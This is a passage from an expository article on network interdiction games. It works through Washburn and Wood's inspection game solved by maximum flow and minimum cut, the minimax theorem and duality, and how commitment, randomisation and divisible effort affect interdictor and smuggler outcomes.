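Israeli and Wood sped up this algorithm with extra requirements that they call supervalid inequalities. After round 3, the interdictor has a plan that forces a seven-hour trip. Without delays, none of the three paths takes longer than that, so any better plan must delay at least one road on each. Only three of the ten possible pairs of roads include a road from every path. A supervalid inequality may rule out an optimal plan, but only if another optimal plan remains or the interdictor has already found one. In their second algorithm, the master problem is to find a set of arcs that includes at least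 one from every path on the list.

Cormican had used Benders decomposition for the maximum-flow version. On a network of 3,200 nodes and 6,280 arcs, it took less than a third as long as a direct method. Cormican often cut the time further, in some cases to a fifth or less, by making the operator spread its flow thinly across the network. When the operator can send the same amount in several ways, the interdictor can see more clearly from a thin spread which arcs the operator depends on.

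Recent work extends these formulations. *An Effective MILP Formulation* gives the interdictor several pairs of origins and destinations and maximizes the total length of their shortest paths, again with a mixed-integer program. *Extracting Alternative Solutions from Benders Decomposition* (2025) finds other optimal and near-optimal solutions to Israeli and Wood's problem, which are useful when travel times are only estimates. In the port example, two other pairs of delays leave the operator with a ten-hour trip. The interdictor could use one of these if a road in the optimal plan turned out to be impossible to delay.

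### How much the operator knows

It is realistic to assume that the interdictor moves first when its action is visible and hard to reverse, as when an air force bombs a bridge. Large detectors at a border crossing are similar, since drivers see them and can tell others.

Assuming that the operator sees the inspection is also cautious, because once the interdictor has chosen its arcs, an operator who knows less can't find a better path than one who knows everything. The result of the two-level problem is therefore a minimum that the interdictor can count on. Nehme argues that it is prudent to treat a smuggler as a strategic thinker, but a smuggler can reason perfectly about where patrols are likely to be without knowing where they are today.

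The main objection is that the model gives the operator this knowledge without requiring any effort to acquire it. Cormican assumes that the operator has "complete knowledge" of the interdiction and reroutes as well as possible. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) weakens the assumption by letting the interdictor choose arcs at random and showing the operator only the probabilities.

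When a patrol is hidden, the cautious assumption that the operator sees it can give a useless answer. In the three-route network, a single visible patrol scores 0 in every position, so the model gives a commander no basis for choosing one and makes the patrol look worthless. Two visible patrols also achieve nothing. But if the commander hides both, keeps one on C and tosses a coin each day to send the other to A or B, they catch the operator with probability 1/2 on A and 1/4 on B or C, which guarantees as much as three visible patrols.

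## Neither player sees the other: the game of Washburn and Wood

*Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, published by Alan Washburn and Kevin Wood in 1995, models an inspection that the operator can't see. The players move simultaneously, although Dahan and Amin later called the game sequential, and both randomise. The operator's "path-selection" strategy assigns a probability to each path, and the interdictor's "arc-inspection" strategy assigns one to each arc.

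Drug interdiction motivated the game. Machado and Sinotti (2004), in *Conflito em Redes*, mention a 1991 study by Steinrauf on seizing precursor chemicals along the roads and rivers around the Mamoré, on the border between Brazil and Bolivia. A patrol there can't watch every landing place, and even a smuggler who knows the region doesn't know where the patrol is on a given day. The game also fits equipment that looks alike. In Nehme's example, every checkpoint on a border has a black box that looks the same, but only some of the boxes contain a detector.

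The model covers a single trip. Washburn points out that applying such a model to repeated attempts assumes that something, perhaps the daily cycle, makes them independent. A probability of 2/7 can be read as two days in seven only if yesterday's choice gives no clue to today's. A smuggler who uses the same road every Monday and Thursday isn't playing a mixed strategy, because the police can learn the timetable.

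### Why definite choices are unstable

Suppose the operator in the three-route network settles on C, where an inspection is least likely to succeed. The interdictor then inspects C. The operator now does better to switch, even to A, where an inspection always succeeds, because the interdictor is not inspecting A. The interdictor then switches to A, and the operator leaves again.

As in the two-road example, whichever routes the players choose, one of them wants to switch, so no pair of definite choices is a Nash equilibrium.

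Both players have to randomise. If the operator always took one route, the interdictor's best response would be to inspect that route every time, and the operator would want to switch routes. If the interdictor always inspected one route, the operator would avoid it, and the interdictor would want to inspect a different one.

### The problem each player solves

Let $x_a$ be the probability that the interdictor inspects arc a. It inspects only one arc at a time, so the chances of catching the operator on the different arcs of a path simply add up. An operator who takes path P is caught with probability equal to the sum of $p_a x_a$ over the arcs of P. The interdictor has to expect the operator to take the path where this sum is smallest, so its problem is

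$$\max_{x}\;\min_{P}\;\sum_{a\in P}p_a x_a\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_a x_a=1,\quad x_a\ge 0 .$$

If we treat $p_a x_a$ as the length of arc $a$, the interdictor divides one unit of inspection among the arcs to make the shortest path as long as possible.

The operator gives each path a probability. Let $y_a$ be the total probability of the paths that include arc a, which is the chance that the operator uses that arc. Inspecting it catches the operator with probability $p_a y_a$, and the interdictor would inspect the arc where this is largest. The operator's problem is therefore

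$$\min_{y}\;\max_{a}\;p_a y_a .$$

The numbers $y_a$ can't be chosen independently, because they have to describe trips through the network. They form a flow of one unit, which means that a total probability of 1 leaves the start and reaches the destination, and a truck is as likely to leave each town in between as to enter it. Any unit flow can be split into paths with probabilities, so the operator can work with arcs and leave the paths until later.

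### Turning detection probabilities into capacities

Suppose the operator wants to keep the detection probability at or below v, whichever arc the interdictor inspects. Then $p_a y_a\le v$ must hold on every arc, so the operator can use arc $a$ with probability at most $v/p_a$. If v is 0.1, the operator can use an arc with p = 1 on at most 10% of trips, and an arc with p = 1/4 on at most 40%.

These limits depend on v, which the operator is trying to find. Dividing everything by v removes the difficulty. Write $f_a=y_a/v$. The limits become

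$$f_a\le \frac{1}{p_a},$$

and the total flow becomes 1/v instead of 1. Making v as small as possible now means making the total flow as large as possible, which is an ordinary maximum-flow problem in which each arc has capacity 1/p. If the maximum flow is F, the lowest detection probability the operator can guarantee is

$$v=\frac{1}{F}.$$

An arc with p = 0 has unlimited capacity, which Machado and Sinotti represent with a very large number. If every arc on some path has p = 0, F is infinite and the operator can cross without risk. They describe the effect of the other capacities as congestion. Arcs with a high detection probability have little capacity and fill up quickly, which pushes the rest of the flow onto safer arcs.

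The interdictor's strategy comes from a minimum cut in the same network. It inspects only the arcs in that cut, each with probability

$$x_a=\frac{1/p_a}{F}.$$

These probabilities add up to 1 because the capacities in a minimum cut add up to F.

Every path includes at least one arc of the cut. The interdictor inspects that arc with probability $1/(p_aF)$ and the inspection succeeds with probability $p_a$, so the chance of detection is at least $1/F$ whatever path the operator takes. The operator uses each arc $a$ with probability $f_a/F$, which is at most $1/(p_aF)$, so inspecting any arc detects the operator with probability at most $1/F$. The value of the game is therefore $1/F$, and neither player gains by deviating from these strategies.

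The argument works because the maximum flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut. Machado and Sinotti express the same fact through linear programs, which are optimization problems with linear objectives and constraints. The two players' problems are duals, so they have the same optimal value. In this game, one becomes the maximum-flow problem and the other the minimum-cut problem.

### One chance in seven

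In the three-route network, the capacities are 1, 2 and 4. The only cut contains all three routes, so F = 7 and the detection probability is 1/7. It was 1/4 when the interdictor saw the path and 0 when the operator saw the inspection.

| Route | Detection probability p | Capacity 1/p | Probability that the operator takes it | Probability that the interdictor inspects it | p × either probability |
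|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| B | 1/2 | 2 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| C | 1/4 | 4 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 |

The last column shows that both guarantees hold. The detection probability is 1/7 for every route against the interdictor's mixture and for every inspection against the operator's mixture.

The two players use the same probabilities on the arcs of a minimum cut, both in this example and in general. A maximum flow fills every arc of the cut, so the operator uses each one with probability $1/(p_aF)$, which is also the probability that the interdictor inspects it. Away from the cut, the probabilities differ because the operator has to travel along arcs that the interdictor never inspects.

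The plan sends the patrol to the forest track on four days out of seven, although it misses three trucks in four there, and to the bridge, where it never misses, on only one. If the patrol kept to the bridge and the ordinary road, the smuggler would always use the track. To make the track as dangerous as the bridge, the patrol has to be there four times as often.

More than half of the successful inspections also take place on the track. The players both choose C with probability 4/7 × 4/7 = 16/49, and a quarter of those meetings end in detection, so the probability of detection on C is 4/49. It is 2/49 on B and 1/49 on A.

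When the equipment on a route improves, the patrol should spend less time there. If a new sensor doubled the detection probability on C to 1/2, C's capacity would fall from 4 to 2 and F would fall from 7 to 5. The patrol would then visit C on two days in five and catch the smuggler with probability 1/5. Doubling the probability on B to 1 would lower F only to 6, so the sensor is more useful on C.

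### A network with junctions

The port example needs a little more work because its paths share roads. Its five capacities are the reciprocals of the detection probabilities:

| Road | Detection probability | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Port to X | 0.2 | 5 |
| Port to Y | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| X to Y | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| X to city | 0.5 | 2 |
| Y to city | 0.4 | 2.5 |

Ford and Fulkerson's maximum-flow algorithm of 1954 finds a path with spare capacity, sends as much as possible along it, and repeats. The path through both towns can take 2.5 units, which fills the roads from X to Y and from Y to the city. The path through X alone can then take 2 more, which fills the road from X to the city. No more flow can reach the city, so F = 4.5 and the detection probability is 2/9, or about 0.22.

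Dividing the two flows by 4.5 gives the operator's strategy. It takes the path through both towns with probability 5/9 and the path through X alone with probability 4/9. The interdictor inspects the road from Y to the city with probability 5/9 and the road from X to the city with probability 4/9. Both roads into the city are then equally dangerous, because 5/9 × 0.4 and 4/9 × 0.5 both equal 2/9. The interdictor never inspects the road from the port to X, even though this operator uses it on every trip, because an inspection there succeeds only a fifth of the time.

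It also does not inspect the road from the port to Y, which has the highest detection probability of the five. A smuggler who takes that road still has to get from Y to the city. Without raising the overall risk, the operator can use the direct road to Y on up to 10/27 of its trips and make correspondingly fewer through both towns. It therefore has many equally good strategies.

On larger networks, the algorithm may have to cancel part of an earlier flow and send it another way. When it can't send any more flow, it marks every town it can still reach from the start by using spare capacity or cancelling flow. The arcs leading out of this group are all full and form a minimum cut. In the port example, the group contains the port, X and Y, and the two roads into the city make up the cut. A single calculation therefore produces both players' strategies.

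The cut also shows that raising the detection probability on the road from the port to X has no effect until it passes about 0.35. Above that level, the two roads out of the port become the minimum cut, and the interdictor should move its patrols there.

If the minimum cut is a single arc, the interdictor does not need to randomise. When the detection probability on the shared entry arc E was 1/5, the capacity of E was 5, less than the total of 7 on the routes beyond it, so the interdictor could always inspect E. The operator still has to randomise over those routes, because an interdictor who could predict the operator's route would do better by inspecting it beyond E.

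### Millions of paths and forty arcs

Without the flow method, the obvious approach is to write down the whole game as a linear program. The interdictor chooses its inspection probabilities and a number v, and makes v as large as possible subject to

$$v\le\sum_{a\in P}p_a x_a\qquad\text{for every path }P .$$

For the row of 21 towns, this program has more than a million such constraints. The maximum-flow problem has 40 unknowns, one for each road, along with the roads' capacities and a balance condition for each of the 19 towns between the start and the destination. Machado and Sinotti call listing the routes burdensome, or even impracticable, on networks of modest size. One medium-sized network they tested had about 58,000 routes.

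If every road in the row has p = 1/2, every capacity is 2 and each stretch between neighbouring towns can carry 4. The detection probability is therefore 1/4. The interdictor can pick any stretch and toss a coin to decide which of its two roads to inspect. The operator needs only two paths that share no road, and can toss a coin to choose between them.

More generally, the operator splits the flow into paths one at a time. It follows arcs that carry flow from the start to the destination, finds the smallest flow along the way, assigns that amount to the path and subtracts it from each arc on the path. Each round empties at least one arc, so a network with 40 arcs needs at most 40 paths, even if it contains many more.

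The operator can also choose a route one link at a time. *Adversary Games in Secure/Reliable Network Routing* (Calinescu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2012) describes a rule for doing this with data packets in a computer network. At each junction, a packet leaves along each link with a probability proportional to the flow on that link. The flow must not run in circles, or a packet might keep returning to the same place. In the row of towns, this means tossing a coin in every town, which spreads the trips over more than a million paths without listing any of them.

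In their version of the game, a designer routes data along a path while an attacker breaks into one link, and the attack always succeeds if that link is on the path. Every p is therefore 1, and F is the number of links in the smallest cut. If that number is r, the attacker picks one of the r links in the cut at random, and the designer picks at random among r paths that share no link. Calinescu and colleagues credit Washburn and Wood with the general result that the value of the game is one divided by the maximum flow.

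### Unknown origins and destinations

The 1995 paper also solves problems in which the interdictor doesn't know where the operator will start or finish. If the operator is free to choose, the network needs only an artificial start, with an arc to every possible origin, and an artificial destination, with an arc from every possible end point. The new arcs have a detection probability of 0, so the interdictor has no reason to inspect them, and the rest of the solution is unchanged.

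The operator's freedom to choose is essential. In their study of smuggling, Machado and Sinotti fix each origin's and destination's share of the traffic, because analysts may have estimates of how much each place produces and consumes. The operator can then choose its routes but not the shares.

Suppose a smuggler can reach a city from two ports. The only route from the first port follows a road with p = 0.1, a bridge with p = 1, and another road with p = 0.1. The only route from the second is a single road with p = 1/4. If the smuggler can choose freely between the ports, the maximum flow is 1 + 4 = 5, so the smuggler starts from the first port on one trip in five and is caught with probability 1/5. But if half the trips have to start at the first port, the interdictor can stay on the bridge every day and catch the smuggler half the time.

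An ordinary maximum flow ignores the shares, so Machado and Sinotti look for the largest flow that respects them. Their algorithm starts from an upper bound on this flow. The second port's road has a capacity of 4 and must carry half the total, so the total can't exceed 8. The first port limits the total to 20 and the city limits it to 14, so the algorithm starts from 8. It caps each port at 4, its share of 8, and computes an ordinary maximum flow. Only 1 unit crosses the bridge and 4 come from the second port, so the new bound is 5.

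With caps of 2.5, the flow falls to 3.5, and then to 2.75. The bounds keep falling towards 2, which corresponds to a detection probability of 1/2. Machado and Sinotti prove that the bounds always converge to the largest flow with the right shares. Each round needs only an ordinary maximum-flow calculation, so the method still avoids listing paths, but it may take many rounds.

### Several inspections

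With k inspections on different arcs, it is natural to guess that the detection probability rises from 1/F to k/F. According to Nehme, the 1995 paper shows that the problem with several inspected arcs can also be solved with a minimum cut, but only under certain conditions. One condition that is enough can be read off from the strategies. To reach k/F, the interdictor has to inspect each arc of the minimum cut with probability

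$$\frac{k}{p_aF},$$

and no probability can exceed 1.

If all these numbers are at most 1, the guess is right. To turn them into patrol orders, the interdictor lays the numbers, which add up to k, end to end as segments of a line k units long. It picks a random point in the first unit, marks further points at one-unit intervals, and inspects the arcs whose segments contain the k points. No segment is longer than one unit, so two patrols never land on the same arc. Every path crosses the cut and meets a detection probability of at least k/F. The operator can keep to its old strategy. Each of the k inspections catches it with probability at most 1/F, so the total probability is at most k/F. On ten parallel routes where every inspection succeeds, for example, three patrols catch the operator with probability 3/10.

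The condition fails in the three-route network with only two patrols. The guess would be 2/7, but it would require a patrol on C with probability 8/7, which is impossible. Keeping one patrol on C and sending the other to A or B at random guarantees only 1/4. The interdictor can't do better, because the operator no longer needs to randomise and can hold the probability to 1/4 by always taking C.

Nehme adapts an idea from the 1995 paper to radiation detectors at border crossings. Each smuggler passes through exactly one crossing, and the detectors all cost the same to install. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to place 20 detectors at 100 crossings, but the smuggler's risk at a crossing depends only on the probability that the crossing has a detector. The interdictor can therefore choose 100 probabilities that add up to 20. Nehme proves that for any such set of probabilities between 0 and 1, there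 is a random way of placing the detectors that produces it.

This shortcut fails when installation costs are unequal. Even finding the best deployment against a known smuggler strategy then becomes an NP-hard knapsack problem. Nehme's exact method builds a list of deployments, much as Israeli and Wood's builds a list of paths. At each step it finds the interdictor's best reply to the smuggler's current strategy and adds it to the list, stopping when no reply does better. An approximate method simulates repeated play. The smuggler keeps a weight on each crossing and, after each round, lowers the weights most where detection was most likely. The two players' strategies, averaged over many rounds, approach an equilibrium.

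Paths that cross several inspected arcs complicate the problem further, because a second inspection on the same path is partly wasted. Bertsimas and colleagues found a similar divide in a related game about how many goods arrive. When the flow has to follow fixed paths, the interdictor's problem can be solved in polynomial time if it removes one arc at random but is NP-hard if it removes two or more. Instead of treating inspections as alike, McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, give the inspector resources with different detection capabilities. The inspector looks for illegal items hidden at separate locations, and neither player knows exactly what the other has available.

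### Several evaders

If n smugglers travel between the same two places and the interdictor wants to catch as many as possible, the single-smuggler solution still works. The interdictor can catch each smuggler with probability at least 1/F, and each smuggler can keep that probability down to 1/F, so the expected number caught is n/F. This result depends on the interdictor's objective being the number caught. If the interdictor only wants to catch at least one smuggler and every inspection succeeds, the smugglers should all take the same path, since spreading out gives the interdictor more places to find one of them.

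Smugglers with different starts and destinations compete for the same safe links. Calinescu and colleagues solve this version for any number of start-destination pairs when the attacker chooses one link, every attack succeeds, and the attacker gains one point for each path it intercepts. The designer routes one unit of flow for each pair to minimize the largest total flow on any link. The attacker treats its probabilities of attacking each link as lengths and chooses them to maximize the sum of the pairs' shortest path lengths. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time, although a single minimum cut does not always give the answer. The same solution applies to one smuggler whose pair is drawn at random with equal probabilities, because the detection probability is then the expected number of intercepted paths divided by the number of pairs.

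With two pairs, they can also solve the game when the attacker hits several links, provided that traffic can use every link in both directions and the number of attacks doesn't exceed the size of the minimum cut. The solution relies on a theorem by Hu about two flows sharing a network, and the result depends on three cuts. Suppose the smallest cut that separates the first pair has three links, the smallest for the second pair has four, and the smallest that separates both pairs at once has five. Each attack then yields on average 1/3 of an interception on the first cut, 1/4 on the second and 2/5 on the third, because traffic from either pair can be intercepted at any link in the third cut. The attacker should choose links at random from those five. Calinescu and colleagues left open the case of three or more pairs and two or more attacks, where flows and cuts no longer match in this way.

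## Announcing probabilities instead of a path

An operator who randomises has to hide each day's route but not the method of choosing it. Suppose the smuggler in the three-route network keeps seven tokens in a bag, one marked A, two marked B and four marked C, and draws one before each trip. The routes then have probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, the mixture that solves the simultaneous game. If an informer tells the police what is in the bag, they still catch the smuggler with probability 1/7. If the informer tells them which token the smuggler drew each day, the probability rises to 3/7 on average.

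### Two things called commitment

Game theorists use "commitment" both when the operator fixes a path that the interdictor sees and when the operator announces only the probability of taking each path. In the usual account of a mixed strategy, which von Stengel (2022) gives in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, the other player can know the probabilities but not the pure strategy that results.

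Other terms are just as easy to misread. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, describe the value of a zero-sum game as an amount that the players can guarantee "even if each player's strategy is known to the other". This is true if "strategy" means the contents of the bag and false if it means the token. "Min-max" and "max-min" also have two uses. Washburn (2014), in *Maxmin Versus Minmax*, considers games in which one player must move first and the other sees that move before choosing. Von Stengel uses the same terms for the best results that players can guarantee by choosing probabilities. The min-max of the three-route game is 1/4 if the operator must choose a definite route and 1/7 if it can choose probabilities.

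The detection probabilities for the three-route network and the port example are:

| What the follower knows | Three-route network | Port example |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's path | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| The operator's probabilities | 1/7 | 2/9 |
| Nothing (simultaneous game) | 1/7 | 2/9 |
| The interdictor's probabilities | 1/7 | 2/9 |
| The arc under inspection | 0 | 0 |

The order of moves affects the result only when the follower sees the leader's actual path or inspection. The difference is largest for the interdictor. A patrol whose location is visible catches nobody in either network, but a patrol that announces well-chosen inspection probabilities does as well as one that keeps them secret.

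### The minimax theorem

The three middle rows agree because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let x be the operator's probabilities, y the interdictor's, and f(x, y) the resulting detection probability. If each player has finitely many pure strategies, then

$$\min_x\max_y f(x,y)\;=\;\max_y\min_x f(x,y),$$

where x and y range over all probability distributions. On the left, the operator announces its probabilities and the interdictor replies. On the right, the interdictor announces first. The simultaneous value always lies between these two results, so when they are equal it must equal them too.

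If the operator announces x in the three-route network, the interdictor inspects the route with the largest detection probability. The operator therefore wants the smallest v that satisfies

$$x_A\le v,\qquad \tfrac12 x_B\le v,\qquad \tfrac14 x_C\le v,\qquad x_A+x_B+x_C=1 .$$

The smallest such v is 1/7, which the bag of tokens achieves.

If the interdictor announces y, the operator takes the route with the smallest detection probability. The interdictor therefore wants the largest u that satisfies

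$$y_A\ge u,\qquad \tfrac12 y_B\ge u,\qquad \tfrac14 y_C\ge u,\qquad y_A+y_B+y_C=1 .$$

The largest such u is also 1/7.

### Why the two answers always agree

Both problems are linear programs, and each is the dual of the other. To see where the dual comes from, suppose someone wants to prove that the operator can't get v below a certain level. One way is to multiply the operator's three inequalities by weights $y_A$, $y_B$ and $y_C$ that are not negative and add up to 1, and then add the results:

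$$y_Ax_A+\tfrac12\,y_Bx_B+\tfrac14\,y_Cx_C\;\le\; v .$$

The left side is the average of $y_A$, $y_B/2$ and $y_C/4$ under the operator's probabilities. It can't be smaller than the smallest of the three, so neither can v. Every choice of the weights $y_A$, $y_B$ and $y_C$ therefore gives a lower bound on v. These weights are the inspection probabilities, and finding the ones that give the highest bound is exactly the interdictor's problem.

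This argument shows only that u can't exceed v. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, the two programs have equal best values if both have feasible solutions. Both do here, since each player can always choose some mixed strategy, so u equals v. Von Stengel proves the minimax theorem this way for any finite payoff matrix. Washburn and Wood's game is a special case in which the two programs reduce to a maximum flow and a minimum cut.

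The minimax theorem came before linear programming duality. When George Dantzig explained his early ideas about linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to the minimax theorem. Deriving duality from the minimax theorem is harder than the reverse. Von Stengel shows that Dantzig's 1951 proof needs an extra assumption strong enough to prove duality by itself, and gives a complete proof without that assumption.

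### The conditions of the theorem

Nehme quotes a more general version of the minimax theorem, due to Fan, that also covers choices other than probabilities. It has two conditions:

- Each player's set of choices is convex and compact. In a convex set, any blend of two allowed choices is also allowed. A compact set of numbers or allocations is bounded and includes its boundary, so a best choice exists.
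- The payoff is convex in the minimizing player's choice and concave in the maximizing player's. This means that, against any fixed choice of the opponent, a blend of two choices does at least as well for the player as the corresponding average of their results.

Probabilities meet both conditions. An equal blend of "always A" and "always C" is a coin toss between A and C, and its result is the average of the two. Definite routes fail the first condition because no route is halfway between the bridge and the forest track. The theorem therefore does not apply to them, and the two orders of play give 1/4 and 0.

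Some interdiction games also give a player infinitely many pure strategies. In the game of Bertsimas and colleagues, the operator knows only the probabilities with which the interdictor removes arcs. The operator can vary the amount it sends along each arc continuously, so no finite matrix can list its choices. Bertsimas and colleagues can still exchange the order by using Wald's version of the theorem, because the interdictor has only finitely many sets of arcs to choose from.

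The minimax theorem also holds when the interdictor sees the token, but for a different payoff matrix, in which the interdictor has 27 strategies instead of three. The value of this larger game is 1/4, whichever player announces its probabilities first. Announcing a mixed strategy does not disadvantage a player in either game. The operator is worse off when the interdictor sees the token because the interdictor can then respond to the draw.

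### The follower need not randomise

Announcing probabilities can change what the follower does, although it doesn't change the value of the game. Once the smuggler has committed to the bag of tokens, an inspection succeeds with probability 1/7 on every route, so the police can inspect the bridge every day, the forest track every day, or whichever route is most convenient.

In the simultaneous equilibrium, the police must use the same mixture themselves, because a smuggler who could count on the patrol being at the bridge would always take B or C. But they don't need to be unpredictable against a smuggler committed to the bag, who can't take advantage of a predictable patrol.

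The police records would look quite different:

| Inspection plan | Patrol and smuggler on the same route | Detection when they are | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1/7 | 1 | 1/7 |
| Always C | 4/7 | 1/4 | 1/7 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 3/7 | 1/3 (average) | 1/7 |

The same is true in reverse. If the police announce that they will inspect A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, the smuggler can drive over the bridge every day. An inspection there always catches him, but the police inspect it only one day in seven.

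A follower may even use an arc that it would never choose in the simultaneous equilibrium. Suppose the smuggler in the port example announces that it will go through both towns with probability 5/9 and through X alone with probability 4/9. An inspection on the road from X to Y then succeeds with probability 5/9 × 0.4 = 2/9, the same as an inspection on either road into the city, so the police can always inspect the road from X to Y. This would fail in the simultaneous game because the smuggler could avoid the police by going straight from X to the city.

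Such a reply is safe only if the leader can't change its plan. If the smuggler notices the patrol at the bridge and refills the bag with C tokens, the police catch nobody. Police who doubt the smuggler's commitment should use the equilibrium mixture themselves, because it guarantees 1/7 whatever the smuggler does.

The leader also has to announce the right probabilities. A smuggler who chooses evenly among the routes is no more likely to be caught by police who use the equilibrium mixture, but police who know about the even choice will inspect A and succeed 1/3 of the time. Publishing the wrong roster also hurts the police. If the patrol spends half its days at A, a third at B and the remaining sixth at C, a smuggler who reads the roster takes C and is caught with probability only 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24.

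In a zero-sum game, replies that are equally good for the follower are also equally good for the leader, so the leader doesn't care which one the follower picks. In other games, those replies can differ in value to the leader, and the leader can sometimes gain by announcing its plan.

### Was the 1995 game sequential?

Washburn and Wood's game is simultaneous, but in 2015 Dahan and Amin described it as sequential, with a leader who chooses a path and a follower who then inspects an arc. They listed simultaneous play as the first difference between their own model and Washburn and Wood's.

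The sequential description doesn't fit the solution in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, where both players randomise. An operator has no reason to randomise if the interdictor sees the chosen path. A planner who trusted the 2015 label would send every truck in the port example through both towns, with a detection probability of 0.4. Under the correct model, the planner would hide the route and randomise, which lowers the probability to 2/9.

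People close to the original work also describe it as simultaneous, including Washburn in 2006 and Nehme in a 2009 dissertation that had Wood on its committee. Dahan and Amin themselves called it a simultaneous game in their 2018 paper with Jaillet.

The error doesn't affect the 2015 results, which concern Dahan and Amin's own game. Their model also differs from the 1995 one in that the operator can send flow along many paths at once, the attacker can disrupt several links, and both incur costs for their actions.

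The mathematics offers one way to arrive at the sequential reading. The operator's problem in the 1995 game is

$$\min_{y}\;\max_{a}\;p_a y_a ,$$

where $y_a$ is now the probability that the operator uses arc a. Read from left to right, the formula has the operator choosing first and the interdictor replying with the worst arc. Nehme remarks that the order of "max" and "min" in such a formula "seems to imply" that one player chooses a mixed strategy first and reveals it. The linear program gives the same impression, because it assumes that the opponent knows the mixture and makes the best reply. But exchanging the order leaves the value unchanged, so Nehme treats the players as choosing their mixed strategies simultaneously.

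Even if the game is read as sequential, the operator reveals only its probabilities. It is easy to go from saying that the operator chooses its probabilities first to saying that it chooses its path first, but this changes the answer from 1/7 to 1/4. Dahan and Amin may have had a different reason for their description.

Descriptions of Bertsimas and colleagues' game also differ on who moves first, but the difference matters less. Dahan and Amin say the operator chooses its flow first. Dahan and colleagues say the interdictor moves first, at random, and that the model is equivalent to a simultaneous game. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that an interdictor who announces only probabilities does as well as one who sees the operator's flow, so both orders give the same value. Their proof relies on the operator being able to split its flow, whereas Washburn and Wood's operator must take a single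 path.

### Effort that can be divided

Randomising makes the order of moves irrelevant because probabilities can be divided among plans in any proportion. Some physical resources can be divided this way too. A commander can't station half of a single patrol at the bridge and half in the forest, but can split a thousand hours of surveillance between them in any proportion. If splitting the hours works at least as well as tossing a coin between two extreme plans, the commander has no reason to randomise or to hide the plan.

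Washburn analyses allocation games of this kind, in which one side spreads a limited resource over the roads of a network to increase losses and the other spreads its own to reduce them. Losses on a road rise in proportion to the first side's resources there. They fall as the second side adds protection, but each unit of protection helps less than the one before. The game therefore meets Fan's conditions, and each side has a definite allocation that remains best even if the other side knows it. Washburn notes that either side can allocate first without changing the result. The protecting side doesn't need to know how large the other side's total resources are.

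Order matters again if the protecting side also chooses how to route its traffic. Washburn gives an example with two identical roads. Protection works best on the same road as all the traffic, but an opponent who sees this will concentrate on that road. If the opponent commits first, it spreads its effort evenly, the protecting side concentrates on one road, and the expected loss is 1/6. If the protecting side commits first, it has to divide its traffic and protection evenly, and the expected loss is 1/4. Washburn's value of 1/4 for the case where neither side moves first appears to be a slip, because the protecting side can toss a coin to decide where to concentrate, which limits the expected loss to 1/6 however the opponent allocates its effort.

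Thresholds can also make randomising useful. If surveillance of a road detects nothing until spending on it exceeds some minimum, splitting a small budget between two roads may achieve nothing on either. Choosing one road at random and spending the whole budget there would then be better.

When only one player can divide its effort, only that player can reveal its plan without loss. Suppose the interdictor in the three-route network can spread its inspection effort, and the detection probability on each route is p times the share of effort there. Shares of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 guarantee a detection probability of 1/7 even if the operator sees them. But the operator has to take one route, and if the interdictor sees which one before allocating its effort, it can put all its effort there. The operator then does best by choosing C, where the detection probability is 1/4.

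Nehme describes a related result by Powell about a defender who spreads resources over several targets. The defender protects the most valuable target until an attack on it would be no more damaging than an attack on the next most valuable, then protects both equally well, and so on until the resources run out. If the attacker and defender value the targets identically, the result is the same in the sequential and simultaneous games, so the defender does not need secrecy.

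*The continuous maximum capacity path interdiction problem* (Tayyebi, Mitra and Sefair, 2022) applies the same levelling idea to a network. The operator wants the path with the largest capacity, where a path's capacity is that of its narrowest arc. The interdictor can reduce the capacity of any arc by any amount, at a fixed cost per unit, until its budget runs out. Its best plan is to choose a cut and cap every arc in it at a certain level. Every path crosses the cut, so no path can have a capacity above that level.

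Suppose a truck can cross one of two bridges, with weight limits of 10 and 7 tonnes, and the interdictor can lower the limits by 5 tonnes in total. The interdictor should take 4 tonnes off the first limit and 1 off the second. Both limits are then 6 tonnes, so it makes no difference which bridge the operator chooses.

Tayyebi and colleagues turn the general problem into a matrix game in which the operator chooses a path and the interdictor chooses a cut to level in this way. They prove that this game always has an equilibrium in pure strategies and conclude that the order of play doesn't affect the payoff. But this conclusion depends on restricting the interdictor to levelled cuts. If the interdictor can spend its budget freely and sees the truck commit to the stronger bridge, it will take all 5 tonnes off that bridge, leaving a limit of 5 tonnes instead of 6. If the operator instead tosses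 a coin to choose the bridge and hides the result, it gets an average limit of at least (10 + 7 − 5)/2 = 6 tonnes, however the interdictor spends its budget. Here too, the interdictor loses nothing by publishing its plan, but the operator has to keep its path secret.

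## When the operator can divide what it sends

An operator with many trucks can publish its plan for the three-route network without increasing its expected losses. Suppose it sends 100 trucks along route A, 200 along B and 400 along C. An inspection catches every truck on A, half of those on B and a quarter of those on C, so the interdictor catches 100 trucks on average whichever route it picks. That is one truck in seven, the same proportion as in the simultaneous game. A single truck on a visible route faced a higher detection probability of 1/4.

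The operator's shares of traffic replace the probabilities that the single smuggler used. An informer could report which token the smuggler drew, but the operator with 700 trucks doesn't need to draw one, so an informer can reveal nothing beyond the published plan.

However, secretly choosing one road and openly splitting the loads give the same result only on average. Suppose an operator has ten loads and two roads, and the interdictor can close one road. If the operator secretly tosses a coin and sends everything down one road, ten loads arrive half the time and none arrive otherwise. If it openly sends five down each road, exactly five arrive. A refinery that shuts down with fewer than six loads would prefer the secret coin toss, while a smuggler who can't survive a total loss would prefer the split. Most models of divisible flow don't capture this difference because they measure only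 the expected amount that arrives.

### Routing first or removing first

In these models every arc has a capacity, and the interdictor removes k arcs outright. In ordinary network interdiction, it removes them first, and the operator then sends as much as it can through what is left. In the maximum robust flow problem, the operator routes its flow first, and the interdictor then removes the k arcs that do the most damage. If $x_P$ is the amount on path P and S is the set of removed arcs, the operator's problem is

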